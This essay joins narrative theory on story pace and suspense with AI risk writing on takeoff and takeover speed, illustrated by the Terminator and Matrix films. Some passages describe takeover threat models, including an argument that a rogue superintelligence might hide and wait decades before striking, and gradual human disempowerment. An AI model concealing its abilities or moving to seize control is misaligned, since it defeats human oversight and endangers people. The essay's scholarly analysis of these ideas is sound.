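# Story Pace and the Timescales of AI Catastrophe in Fiction

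## How stories handle time, and what a fast or slow AI takeover means

Stories in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes power from people are common in film and science fiction, and the takeover can last anywhere from seconds to centuries. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network decides humanity's fate in a microsecond, and the survivors then fight its machines for decades. An audience can watch a war, with its soldiers, losses and some hope of winning, but not a decision that takes a microsecond.

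Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI argue about the same durations because the time available limits what anyone could do in response. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that films and novels might distort people's judgement of which disasters are likely. Checking that suggestion against actual stories takes some vocabulary from literary theory, which has ways of measuring time in a narrative, and from the argument about AI, where writers have used "fast" and "slow" in several senses.

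### Story time and telling time

Story time is the time that passes for the characters. Telling time is the number of pages, minutes of film or episodes a work takes to cover a given span of story time. *Time* (Scheffel, Weixler and Werner, 2013), an entry in an online handbook of narrative theory, traces the distinction through several schools of criticism. In the 1940s, the German critic Günther Müller saw no basic difference between measuring telling time in minutes and measuring it in printed pages. This lets us compare a film with a novel, at least in proportions, such as half the running time against half the pages.

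In *Narrative Discourse* (1972), which he built on a close reading of Proust, the French theorist Gérard Genette compared the two times to define four speeds: scene, summary, ellipsis and pause. His list had no place for slow motion, and Seymour Chatman, who adapted the scheme to film, added a fifth speed called stretch. The theory chapter *Narrative Time*, which also sets out Genette's formulas, calls it an "expanded scene", and *Movement and Flow*, Creative Nonfiction's guide to pacing for writers, calls it "dilation".

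| Speed | Telling time (TT) against story time (ST) | Example from an imagined AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | TT = ST | Two engineers argue over whether to cut the power, in dialogue that takes about as long to read as to speak. |
| Summary | TT is shorter than ST | One paragraph covers the six years in which ministries hand their budgets to the system. |
| Ellipsis | TT = 0 while ST passes | A chapter closes on the night before the launch, and the next opens eleven years later. |
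| Pause | TT passes while ST = 0 | The narrator describes the data centre for a page and nothing happens. |
| Stretch | TT is longer than ST | Three pages follow a calculation that lasts a millisecond. |

The equals sign in the first row is a convention. *Narrative Time* points out that readers accept the illusion that a scene takes as long to read as its events take to happen, and that many scenes in plays and films run faster than life, yet audiences don't object.

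Underwood (2018), in *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes*, doubted that scene and summary are separate kinds of narration and measured pace instead. He and two graduate students, Sabrina Lee and Jessica Mercado, divided ninety novels from almost three centuries between them. They took sixteen passages of about 250 words, a little less than a page, from each novel and estimated how much story time passed in each passage. A page covered several days on average in the early eighteenth century and about thirty minutes by the twentieth. The slower books also tended to contain more physical description and, to a lesser degree, more dialogue.

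Underwood warns against multiplying such an average by the length of a book to estimate how much time the story covers. Four hundred pages at half an hour each come to about eight days, yet novels commonly cover twenty or thirty years. Most of those years must pass in a few passages of summary and some gaps. A modern novelist can include a slow catastrophe, such as a forty-year decline, but at the usual pace it will take up a small part of the book, and the scenes will be about something else.

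### What "takeoff" means

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

He models the process with a simple ratio, which a reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives as:

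Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom expects the effort to rise once machines reach human level, first because success attracts money and people, and then because the AI starts to do the work. The crossover is his term for the point at which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. After that, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays level or falls, growth becomes explosive. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but that nobody can rule out a slow one.

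The guide calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and disagrees with it. On that reading, the weak step comes before the crossover. Effort on promising technologies rises all the time, but one comment below the guide objects that this is far from a single project growing until it supplies about as much of its own inputs as the rest of the world does.

The terms have also shifted since 2014. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, uses the older pair "hard" and "soft". A hard takeoff is a swift break in history, which he illustrates with a fictional vignette about an android, while a soft one is incremental and produces relatively stable machines. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast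 by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Some people had called this sort of takeoff slow, but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Bostrom's scale is more useful for fiction because it measures calendar time, so a story that runs for four years does not count as slow.

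### Takeoff and takeover

How quickly an AI becomes intelligent and how quickly it gains control are separate questions. Takeover time is the story time from an AI's first move for control to the point of no return, after which people can no longer reverse the outcome, whether or not they know it. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the takeover in Bostrom's scenario has four phases and self-improvement is only one of them, so an AI that has finished improving itself must still act to gain control.

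Takeoff and takeover can happen at different speeds, and either can be the faster one. Companies and armies might install slightly better systems every year for thirty years, until one night the systems lock every official out. Or a machine might become superintelligent over a weekend and then do nothing noticeable for forty years. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* makes a case for this second pattern. A digital entity that does not age can plan much further ahead than people usually do, so it may prefer restraint and concealment to a quick strike. Waiting is also risky, because a rival system might appear or people might replace the waiting system before it acts.

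A third kind of outcome is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture in small steps, without a strike or anyone seizing power. Both the first move and the point of no return are hard to date.

Contest time is the story time during which people resist with some chance of changing the outcome. It can come before the takeover, when engineers try to stop a launch, or after it, when survivors fight back. If the survivors win, the point of no return never arrived, so takeover time runs only to the moment when the machines gained effective control. A fast takeoff especially threatens contests before the takeover. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to deal with the resulting problems far faster than human institutions are designed to, with little room for deliberation or trial and error. A fast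 takeoff can still leave time for a contest, because a machine that waits forty years gives people forty years in which they might discover it.

### Bostrom's good-story bias

In one paragraph of a 2002 paper surveying the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential, Bostrom describes what he calls the good-story bias. He supposes that people's intuitions about which futures are plausible come from television, films and novels, since much of what people encounter about the future is fiction or other entertainment. The scenarios that reach an audience are mostly those that make a good story, so they would feel more familiar and more real than others, whatever their probability. Careful thinkers should therefore suspect that their own intuitions overrate such scenarios.

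His example is humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and no other civilization to replace it. He asks when the reader last saw a film about that, and remarks that it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", though it may be much more probable than human heroes repelling an invasion of monsters or robot warriors. He proposes correcting for this by raising one's credence (the probability one gives to a hypothesis) in the boring possibilities and lowering it in the dramatic ones. Probability then shifts towards the existential risks that would be hard to sell as a story. The total probability of existential catastrophe may rise as well, presumably because the heroes of the familiar plots tend to win.

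This argument depends on its first step, which Bostrom does not claim to have proved. His paragraph opens with "Suppose", under the heading "Psychological biases?" He calls the data on how people misjudge risk ambiguous, and the findings he lists conflict. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, and 94 per cent of sociologists in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Many people believe that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes, but Bostrom also cites a study suggesting that the data fit a public that estimates risks more or less rationally. None of these findings is about fiction. Bostrom adds that even firm evidence about personal risks would need careful handling before anyone applied it to human extinction.

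A general rule of favouring dull hypotheses would also raise the probability of the dullest forecast, that no catastrophe happens. Bostrom avoids this problem by applying the correction only among existential risks, but his account of the bias does not show how far to correct. His example also fits AI imperfectly, because his dull extinction leaves nothing in humanity's place, whereas a machine takeover would leave at least the machines.

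*Good-Story Bias*, on the forum LessWrong, gives a later definition that places the fault with the forecaster instead of the audience. Under this definition, people shape predictions to sound good as stories, although nature does not shape events that way. Testing the earlier definition requires studies of what viewers and readers come to believe, while testing this one requires looking at how forecasters write.

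### The two-sided claim and how to test it

Bostrom's example concerns only sudden disasters. A broader claim, which extends his reasoning, is that fiction leaves out both catastrophes that are over before anyone can resist and catastrophes so diffuse that there is never a particular thing to resist. His paper offers some basis for the second part. He distinguishes "bangs", relatively sudden disasters that end in extinction, from "whimpers", in which a civilization drifts gradually but irrevocably away from the things people value. He notes that a whimper may take a very long time, although early choices may settle it. He does not connect whimpers with the good-story bias, so that link is an inference from his remark about risks that make poor narratives.

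That inference is not obviously safe. Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example of a static world order that permanently stops human progress, without needing a battle. Underwood points to Daniel Defoe's *A Journal of the Plague Year*, whose narrator can treat a week and its 388 deaths as a single event and on some pages prints tables of deaths by parish. Neither book is about AI, but they suggest that the difficulty of narrating a diffuse disaster is one of technique, which a writer can solve by starting after the loss or by counting the dead instead of following them individually.

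Testing the claim on stories about AI requires recording the same four things for each work: the takeover time, the contest time, the telling time given to each, and the devices the author uses to set these lengths, such as a deadline, a long concealment, or a narrator who looks back from centuries later. Plot summaries usually leave out the telling time. Two films might both contain a ten-minute takeover, but one might mention it in a line of dialogue while the other spends an hour on it.

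Bostrom's paper contains a story short enough to show how this works. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, which kills the person who asked. The takeover time is unstated, and the contest time is zero. The telling time is one sentence, all of it about the takeover. The narrative devices are summary and an instruction that the machine carries out too literally. The story works as a thought experiment, but a film version would need at least a second character.

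Some entries will be rough, because many authors give only hints instead of dates, and readers interpret these differently. When Underwood and his two colleagues all read the same six novels, their estimates for each passage correlated at 0.78, where 1 would be perfect correlation. They broadly agreed but still differed over details such as how long a dinner takes. Errors of that size wouldn't hide the difference between ten minutes and ten years, but they might hide the difference between two years and three. The choice of works also limits what the entries can show. One well-made story without a contest is enough to refute the claim that fiction never tells such stories, but showing that they are rare would require counting them across a large body of fiction chosen without regard to pace.

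## Why writers prefer a contest with an uncertain end

Bostrom remarked that a sudden extinction without warning wouldn't be much fun to watch, but he did not explain why. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2015) offers part of an explanation. The economists observe that people seek out information they cannot use, such as who is winning a tennis match or who committed the murder in a novel, and work out how an entertainer should release it. In Dubner's *How to Create Suspense*, Ely describes the craft as making sparing use of a scarce resource, the ability to change someone's beliefs.

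### A fixed budget of doubt

In a story about an AI takeover, the audience holds at each moment some probability p that humans will win. A scene or chapter brings news, and p moves. In the economists' model, a moment is suspenseful if p may be about to move a long way. They take the expected squared change in p at the next step and apply a function u, which is increasing and concave: it rises with the expected change, but more and more slowly, as a square root does. Over a story with T steps,

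Total suspense = the sum, over all T steps, of u(expected squared change in p at that step)

Surprise is a separate quantity in the model and depends on how far p has just moved. An engineer about to open a log file creates suspense whatever the file contains, but only some contents will surprise anyone.

The model assumes a rational audience, which cannot expect p to rise or to fall on average. If viewers expected good news in the next scene, they would have raised p already. This limits how much p can move in total. Suppose that a single announcement settles everything. With probability p the humans win and p rises by 1 − p; with probability 1 − p they lose and it falls by p. The expected squared change is

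p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Splitting the announcement in two leaves this total the same. If the first chapter moves the audience's probability that humans win from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, the squared change is 0.0625. The second chapter reveals the outcome, and from either value its expected squared change is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The two add up to 0.25, which is p(1 − p) at the start. Ely and colleagues call this total a "budget of variance". Their formula adds up the squared changes for every outcome, so a story with two outcomes has a budget of 2p(1 − p). Counting only the probability that humans win, as here, halves the budget but does not affect comparisons between stories.

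For a given p, a writer can therefore choose only how to spread the budget. Because u is concave, many small portions produce more suspense than one large one. The article compares two murder mysteries. Novel A releases clues in every chapter. In novel B, nothing happens for the first third, one chapter names the murderer, and nothing happens after that. A story in which an AI wins unopposed in chapter twelve has the same structure as novel B.

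### One reveal or a hundred steps

The square root is the article's baseline choice for u, and it gives these figures:

| p at the start | Steps | Expected squared change per step | Suspense per step | Total suspense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.000099 | about 0.01 | about 1 |

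Revealing the outcome over a hundred steps rather than all at once multiplies suspense by ten, whether the odds start even or at one in a hundred. Even odds produce about five times as much suspense as odds of one in a hundred. An author who thinks people would have almost no chance against a superintelligence therefore has a reason to give them a better chance in the story.

A story has as little suspense when viewers are 99 percent sure the humans will win as when they are 99 percent sure the humans will lose. Viewers who have watched the heroes switch off the machine in twenty films may well start out that sure of a win. Ely and colleagues describe a related problem for a mystery novelist who is tempted to overturn the evidence on the last page of every book. If she does, her readers learn to expect the trick, and early clues no longer change what they believe. On this reasoning, a genre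 needs some stories in which the humans lose, or viewers will stop doubting the outcome of any of them.

An even spread means that the expected squared change in p is the same at each step, not that p moves by the same amount each time. In the best hundred-step story that starts at 0.5, p stands at 0.75 or 0.25 after 25 steps, at about 0.85 or 0.15 after 50, and at 0.9975 or 0.0025 just before the end. Most steps slightly confirm what the audience already thinks. Occasionally a plot twist moves p to the other side of 0.5, and these twists become rarer and larger as the story goes on. At the second step, a twist has about a 15 per cent chance of happening and would move p by 12 percentage points. Halfway through, the chance is about one in 200 and the move would be about 71 points. The formula implies roughly one twist in the whole story. Many thrillers follow this pattern, with the machines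 slowly gaining control until something goes wrong for them very late.

The table also seems to favour long stories, but that result is weaker. The paper calls it "unappealing" that adding steps raises the total when what counts as a step is arbitrary, and suggests dividing by the square root of T. After that correction, the hundred-step story at even odds scores 0.5, the same as the one-step story, and a hundred-step story that gives everything away in one step scores only 0.05. The table therefore still supports an even contest, but its support for a long one depends on whether the correction is applied. The paper adds that a novel or a game can be too long.

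### Matches, card games and short stories

The article leaves to later research the question of whether real audiences want what the model recommends. Most of the answers come from sport and games. *Unscripted drama* (Forrest, Tena and colleagues, 2019) used nearly 50,000 minute-by-minute observations of television audiences for English Premier League football. It found that suspense and surprise explained part of the demand, as did "shock", the gap between the odds before the match and the current odds. *Modeling Story Expectations* (Fong, Gui and Yang, 2024) reports a study by Simonov and colleagues of people watching video games online, in which suspense about the winner predicted viewing but surprise did not. In a laboratory task based on blackjack, *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) also found support for the definition of suspense.

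Tests on fiction are harder, as Fong and colleagues point out, because a novel, unlike a match, usually doesn't have a short list of possible results. In *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, Wilmot and Keller (2020) ran a language model on short stories that people had rated for suspense. The expected reduction in uncertainty about what comes next predicted the ratings better than a measure of how unexpected the latest events were. This fits the economists' decision to treat suspense as anticipation.

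Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured how hard it is to predict a story's ending. After each sentence, from a tenth of the way into a story until just before its end, a language model wrote a hundred guesses at the ending, and a second model judged whether each guess matched. About 61 per cent of guesses were still wrong in the last fifth of *New Yorker* stories, compared with 31 and 38 per cent for two collections of amateur stories and 22 per cent for stories by ten language models that do well on a creative-writing leaderboard. Five expert readers rated six machine-written stories for tension, and their ratings broadly agreed with the measure (a rank correlation of 0.66), though six stories is a small sample.

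The endings of professional fiction tend to stay hard to guess until late in the story. Joy Williams's "The Fellow" is an exception, with so little plot that only about 40 per cent of guesses over the whole story were wrong. A wrong guess also doesn't show that a reader cares about the answer.

### Pleasures that need no doubt

The model does not account for several things that people plainly enjoy. People rewatch thrillers even though they know the ending, which fixes p at 0 or 1 from the opening titles and should make suspense zero throughout. They also enjoy tragedies that announce the hero's death in the prologue. The model treats a possible rise in p the same as a possible fall of equal size, so it does not capture dread. An audience watching the last small hope fade may feel a great deal even though p has hardly any room left to move. Dramatic irony depends on a gap between what the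 audience knows and what the characters know, but the model includes only the audience's beliefs.

Ely and colleagues set aside prose and acting, and they note that suspense requires an interest in the outcome. People feel little when nothing is at stake, and when too much is, as when they await the result of surgery, they are not in the mood for entertainment. In the economists' model, a spoiler reduces suspense to its minimum, but they cite an experiment by Christenfeld and Leavitt (2011) in which readers preferred stories with the ending given away. They doubt the result because it appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler separately, and not when they worked it into the text, so readers may have been giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

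Writers can also build suspense around something other than the outcome of the takeover. In the model, an audience can care about some outcomes more than others, and a reader of a murder mystery may want to know only whether the main character is guilty. Similarly, a novel could make it clear on page one that humanity has lost and keep the reader wondering whether one technician will reach her daughter. Such a story would have plenty of suspense without a contest over the takeover. The model can therefore explain why contests are common, but it doesn't show that a story without one must fail.

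### Doubt against speed

A step in the model is a moment when the audience learns something, such as a point in tennis or a chapter in a novel. The formulas don't refer to the hours or years that pass for the characters, so the model constrains telling time but not story time. Marginal Revolution's *Time Passages* (2023) compares Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which covers two billion years, with James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which uses more words to cover one day. A writer can summarise a century in one step or stretch a second over fifty steps, so the speed of a catastrophe cannot by itself keep it out of fiction.

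The outcome can already be settled, as long as readers don't know it. Ely and colleagues apply the same mathematics to an election, whose result does not exist until people vote, and to a game show in which a suitcase was full or empty from the start. A detective novel is like the game show, since the murder is over before the investigation begins. An AI could likewise take control in a microsecond before the first page, and the book could follow the people who gradually find out.

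In this model, each small step of a slow catastrophe creates suspense only if it could have gone the other way. Suppose that people lose a little more influence in every chapter and readers notice the pattern. Readers will then drop p close to zero by chapter five, rather than lowering it by one point per chapter, and the remaining chapters will have almost no budget left. Predictability removes the suspense, and a catastrophe that took a week could be just as predictable.

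These points suggest that writers may avoid outcomes that leave the audience no doubt and the characters no decisions, whatever the duration. This explanation competes with the claim that fiction leaves out both sudden and slow catastrophes because of how long they last. The two are easy to confuse because duration and doubt are often linked. A takeover that lasts a second usually leaves nobody time to choose anything, and harm that spreads over decades rarely offers one moment when a choice would settle the outcome. A deadline, by contrast, gives the characters a decision to make and leaves the result uncertain.

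Stories in which duration and doubt vary separately can distinguish the two explanations. If duration matters most, takeovers lasting seconds or generations should be absent or get only a line or two, even where the author could have kept the result uncertain. If doubt matters most, such takeovers should appear at length whenever the author has found a character with a choice to make and an ending that readers can't foresee, while takeovers lasting two or three years with neither should be rare. A successful story with no decision and no doubt about anything would be evidence against the explanation based on doubt, and evidence that the pleasures the model omits matter.

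### Half an hour to the page

Writers are free to summarise a century, but modern novelists seldom move that fast, and a page of their fiction covers about half an hour of story time. Underwood first calculated that narration had slowed a hundredfold between the early eighteenth and the early twentieth century. Openings and endings had extra weight in that estimate, because four of the sixteen passages sampled from each novel always covered its first and last 500 words. When Underwood reduced that weight, the estimate fell to about seventyfold. Some of the ninety novels were chosen at random from a digital library and others were bestsellers or classics, but the trend did not differ consistently between the groups.

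Underwood found that the slowing of story pace was under way in the eighteenth century and levelled off in the early twentieth, just as the modernists were writing. This is almost the reverse of the account critics had tended to give, which credited modernists such as Proust with dropping summary and keeping only scenes. Outright gaps in the story became more common but stayed too rare to explain the slowing. A smaller set of biographies showed no comparable change, which suggests that the slowing had more to do with fiction than with how people experienced time.

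Underwood contrasts Defoe's *Robinson Crusoe* with twentieth-century fiction. The novel has plenty of violence, but Defoe tends to summarise it from a distance, an hour or two at a time. He never shows Crusoe's fingers slipping one by one off the edge of a cliff, the kind of close view that twentieth-century fiction often gives.

Close narration suits a single night better than thirty years, so a catastrophe's speed does have some influence, but this comes from custom, not from any need for suspense. Writers also follow the custom loosely. Pace varies enormously between novels of the same century, and Underwood notes that science fiction quite often spans centuries.

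Measuring pace across many books has become faster and cheaper since the original study, which took three readers several months. In *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction*, Underwood (2023) gave language models four worked examples and prompted them to summarise a passage, reason about how much time it covered, and report the answer in minutes. GPT-4's estimates for 121 passages correlated with the human estimates at 0.68, and a cheaper model's estimates for 483 passages correlated at 0.59. The human readers agreed with one another at 0.74, while older methods based on counting words reached 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment took a couple of days and cost $22.

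The same method could measure pace in several hundred novels about AI. Suspense is harder to measure. Underwood would not feel comfortable inventing a definition and having a model apply it to a thousand books, because several people must first agree that the definition matches what they recognise as suspense.

### Four parts of a film

Films have their own habits of telling time. Screenwriting manuals, following Syd Field, usually divide a feature into three acts of 30, 60 and 30 minutes. Kristin Thompson (2011), in *Cognitive scientists 1, screenplay gurus 0*, summarises the different account she had given in a book twelve years earlier. Most classical Hollywood features, she argues, have four large parts of about 25 to 30 minutes each:

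- The setup introduces the characters and their situation.
- The complicating action changes the situation or the characters' aims.
- The development consists largely of struggle against obstacles, and often moves the story forward less than the other parts.
- The climax brings the result, usually with an epilogue.

Thompson analysed ten films closely and timed ninety more, ten from each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. In most of them, each part lasted 25 to 35 minutes. Longer films tend to have more parts rather than longer ones, so *Amadeus*, at 160 minutes, has five. The psychologist James Cutting and two of his students later looked for physical signs of the pattern in Hollywood films released between 1935 and 2005. The longest shots clustered at the beginning, the end and the three points that divide a film into quarters. Shots near the middle of a part were, on average, up to 1.1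 seconds shorter. The team had started from Thompson's four parts and left out films too long to fit them, so the result supports her scheme but is not fully independent evidence for it.

For takeover stories, the turning points between a film's parts matter more than the length of each part. In Thompson's account, a turning point usually comes when the main characters form a goal or change it. A four-part film has three of these turning points, and its climax starts roughly 75 to 90 minutes in. A machine that wins in a microsecond can provide one turning point, but the film needs two more at which people can still form or change their goals. If the machine's victory leaves them unable to do that, the writer has to put the other two before it.

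Half an hour of screen time can cover one night or ten years. Thompson observes that a surprising number of films have a montage soon after the midpoint, and she suspects that the fades and dissolves common in the development cover gaps in time. The scheme therefore pushes writers to keep characters making decisions, but it puts much less constraint on how long the events last. Some films don't follow the scheme. *The Pink Panther* runs for more than 52 minutes before its first turning point, and Thompson can't identify any turning points in *It's a Mad, Mad, Mad, Mad World*.

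## The Terminator films: a strike in minutes, a war of decades

Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war and later sends robots back in time to kill the people who will defeat it. James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) has the fullest account of how the war begins. A reprogrammed robot tells the heroes that within three years a company called Cyberdyne will become the largest supplier of computers to the American military, and its systems will fly stealth bombers without crews. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from human commanders. At 2:14 a.m. on 29 August it becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies in America.

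In the screenplay opening that Rhizome quotes, the strike kills three billion people, about half of everyone alive in 1997. The passage begins in the ruins of Los Angeles on 11 July 2029, almost thirty-two years after the strike, with the war against the machines still going on.

The takeover itself is much shorter. Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* includes the line from the first film in which Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, says that Skynet "decided our fate in a microsecond". A long-range missile needs about half an hour to reach its target, so everything from the decision to the loss of human control would take an hour or two. Before the strike, people resist only while the operators try to switch Skynet off, which apparently lasts minutes, but they go on fighting for three decades afterwards. The handover of bombers and defence decisions to computers takes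 another three years and looks like the start of a gradual loss of control. Cameron therefore covers both a sudden catastrophe and a slower one in a single short conversation in *Terminator 2*.

### How much of the films shows the war

*The Terminator* never shows the nuclear strike. It opens in the ruins of 2029, moves to Los Angeles in May 1984, and returns to the war only in Reese's memories. In *Terminator vs. Terminator*, Brians (1995) found the nuclear war "barely sketched in" and the film structured like a car chase. The plot hardly depends on the prologue. In a 1983 draft on the site Movie script stuff, the robot is taking a man's clothes and walking present-day streets by the fourth scene.

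The sequel begins with traffic and a playground in the sunshine. Filmsite's *Terminator 2* describes a white light that wipes out the scene, followed by a caption that reads "Los Angeles, 2029". The cut skips almost thirty-two years. The battle that follows lasts barely two and a half minutes, according to WhatCulture's *20 Greatest Opening Movie Scenes Of All Time*. The film shows the strike again much later, in a nightmare of Sarah Connor, the mother of the future resistance leader. In the longer Special Edition, as timed by Screenplay How To's *Terminator 2 Analysis*, the nightmare comes at 89 minutes, and the scenes in which she wakes and decides to act end at about 96.

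| | *The Terminator*, 107 minutes | *Terminator 2*, 137 minutes in cinemas |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | Never shown; Reese describes it | A flash at the start, a nightmare of at most a few minutes, and one conversation |
| War in 2029 | A few minutes, in a prologue and Reese's memories | About two and a half minutes |
| Chase in the present | Nearly all the rest, covering about two days | Nearly all the rest, covering three nights and the two days between them |

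Cameron did slow down for a few seconds of the destruction. He liked the shot of the blast crossing Los Angeles so much that he had it made twice as long, according to Cartoon Brew's (2016) account of the nightmare's special effects. But the nightmare as a whole plays very quickly. The effects team left out most of a planned effect of buildings heating up before the blast hits them, because it slowed the action. The production also dropped a scene of a missile leaving its silo, so the film never shows the moment when Skynet acts.

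Budget could instead explain these proportions. Brians notes that Cameron had always wanted to make a special-effects film but that a $6.5 million budget prevented it. The sequel cost $102 million, according to Filmsite, and still has only two and a half minutes of future war. WhatCulture's *10 Incredible Movie Scenes You Never Got To See* reports that Cameron had planned a much longer battle, so cost may have mattered the second time too. Even so, the chase sustains both films with very little of the war, which probably could not have sustained either film alone.

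### How a lost war becomes a contest

A nuclear war on this scale kills billions but leaves billions alive, so Skynet's victory is incomplete from the first day. In *On the Beach*, by contrast, fallout from a nuclear war spreads across the globe and kills everyone. Brians attributes much of the story's appeal to that relentlessness, and suggests that universal death comforts an audience because it relieves people of responsibility. If he is right, a story can be popular without leaving its outcome in doubt. The characters in *On the Beach* can still choose how to spend their last months.

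After the nuclear strike, Skynet sends machines to hunt the survivors individually. A missile exchange is over before anyone can do much about it, whereas one robot can pursue one waitress through a nightclub, a police station and a factory, and at each stop she might escape. The hunt also turns the enemy into a character viewers can watch. Brians was dismayed in 1984 to find a young audience cheering for the robot, although its mission was to ensure the extermination of the human race. The economists' model of suspense allows for this, since viewers have to care about the result but don't have to want the humans to win.

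The films narrow the war further by making victory depend on one man, the resistance leader John Connor. His death, or his mother's before he is born, could reverse it. Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* summarises a scene in the first film in which a police psychologist asks why Skynet didn't just kill Connor in 2029. Reese answers that Skynet had no alternative, because the humans had already smashed its defences and killing their leader then would have changed nothing.

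Time travel then moves the fighting to a period before the strike. In *The Terminator* the nuclear war is certain, and the only uncertainty is whether Sarah will live to have her son. Brians disliked this fatalism and thought it made the film a survivalist fantasy. *Terminator 2* makes the war uncertain. Sarah, her son and the reprogrammed robot persuade Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, to help them destroy that work. They break into Cyberdyne's laboratory that night.

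The raid takes about ten minutes of the Special Edition, four times as long as the future battle in the opening. In the script printed in ST News' *Terminator II*, the characters smash disk drives, wire explosives to the computers and open a vault with two keys while police surround the building. Dyson, shot and dying, holds a heavy book above the detonator to make the police retreat. Cameron draws out Dyson's last moment by showing what he sees before his arm drops. The cloud of a hydrogen bomb, from the war the raid is meant to prevent, fills the frame and recedes, and then his children run in slow motion.

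Brians calls the crucial scientist whose elimination can save the world one of the oldest clichés of bad science-fiction film. He argues that a weapon rarely depends on one inventor. The Soviet Union, for example, developed its own atomic bomb. The cliché also lets the story cover a shorter period. Four people can stop a technology in one night if it depends entirely on one company's files and a chip in its vault. Stopping one that many laboratories are developing would take years of treaties, inspections and arguments about money.

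### Postponing Judgment Day

Cameron filmed an ending in which an elderly Sarah watches children play in a peaceful future, but he left it out of the theatrical version, which closes on a dark road and leaves the future open. *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), directed by Jonathan Mostow, built on that open ending. As RellimZone's *Movie Review* (2013) puts it, the raid had "merely postponed" Judgment Day, the series' name for the nuclear strike. In Mostow's film, an Air Force research unit, rather than Cyberdyne, builds Skynet, which partly answers Brians's objection about the irreplaceable inventor.

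For most of *Terminator 3*, John Connor and his future wife flee a new killer robot and try to reach her father, who runs the military unit that developed Skynet. Late in the film, he sends them to a mountain base, where they hope to destroy what they believe is Skynet's central computer before the missiles launch. They find an old fallout shelter instead. Skynet is software running on machines all over the world, with no centre to destroy, and the robot protecting them has been steering them to safety. By the time they reach the mountain, they have no chance of preventing the war, but the film keeps up the suspense by hiding this from both them and the audience. The war begins in the last minutes, and Connor survives to hear people on the radio calling for someone to take command.

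Greatest Films dates this version of Judgment Day to 2004 and the next film, *Terminator Salvation* (2009), to 2018. Unlike the rest of the series, *Salvation* takes place mainly during the war. The television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, which began in 2008, moved the catastrophe to 2011, and *Terminator Genisys* (2015) moved it to 2017. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes did stop Skynet in the 1990s, but another AI, Legion, starts another war.

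Each new date falls one to three years after the work's release. A story in which people in the present can still prevent the war needs the war to be close but still in the future, and every few years the latest date passes. Nobody derived the dates from a forecast of AI progress.

Cameron has since complained that real events move too fast for him. Ruimy (2025), in *James Cameron Admits Having a “Hard Time” Writing New ‘Terminator’ Movie*, reported in August on his CNN interview about writing a new *Terminator* story. The Express Tribune (2025) described him as struggling to complete the script, but his own words suggest that he had barely begun. In Popverse's fuller quotation, he said he had made little progress because he could think of nothing to write "that won't be overtaken by real events". He worries that a film will look out of date, but does not say in this remark how long an actual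 takeover would last.

### Prisoners in *The Matrix*, extinction in *Horizon Zero Dawn*

In *The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, the machines won their war long before the story begins. They keep most of humanity unconscious in pods, in a simulation of the late twentieth century, and use their bodies for power. The rebel leader Morpheus explains the war in one speech and thinks the current year is close to 2199. A later short film, *The Second Renaissance*, tells the history at length. The machines' need for live bodies gives the writers a reason for many people to have survived, so that someone could free them two centuries after the defeat.

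The machines' reason for keeping people alive in *The Matrix*, to generate electricity, is poor. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls it "highly unlikely" and remarks that a human body generates only as much electricity as a potato but takes far more resources to farm. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 100 watts and cannot give off more than that for long, so the machines would do better to burn the food. Morpheus also mentions a form of fusion, which makes the people seem even less necessary. The plot would work just as well if the machines needed people for something else, such as labour or knowledge. In *The Terminator*, for example, Reese says that Skynet's camps keep some prisoners alive to load the bodies of the others.

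*The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) gives another reason for a long resistance. The machines have destroyed the rebels' city five times and let people rebuild it, because a refuge for those who reject the simulation helps keep the rest under control. People have been fighting for generations, but much of that apparent contest time was part of the machines' system, so for most of it they had little chance of changing anything.

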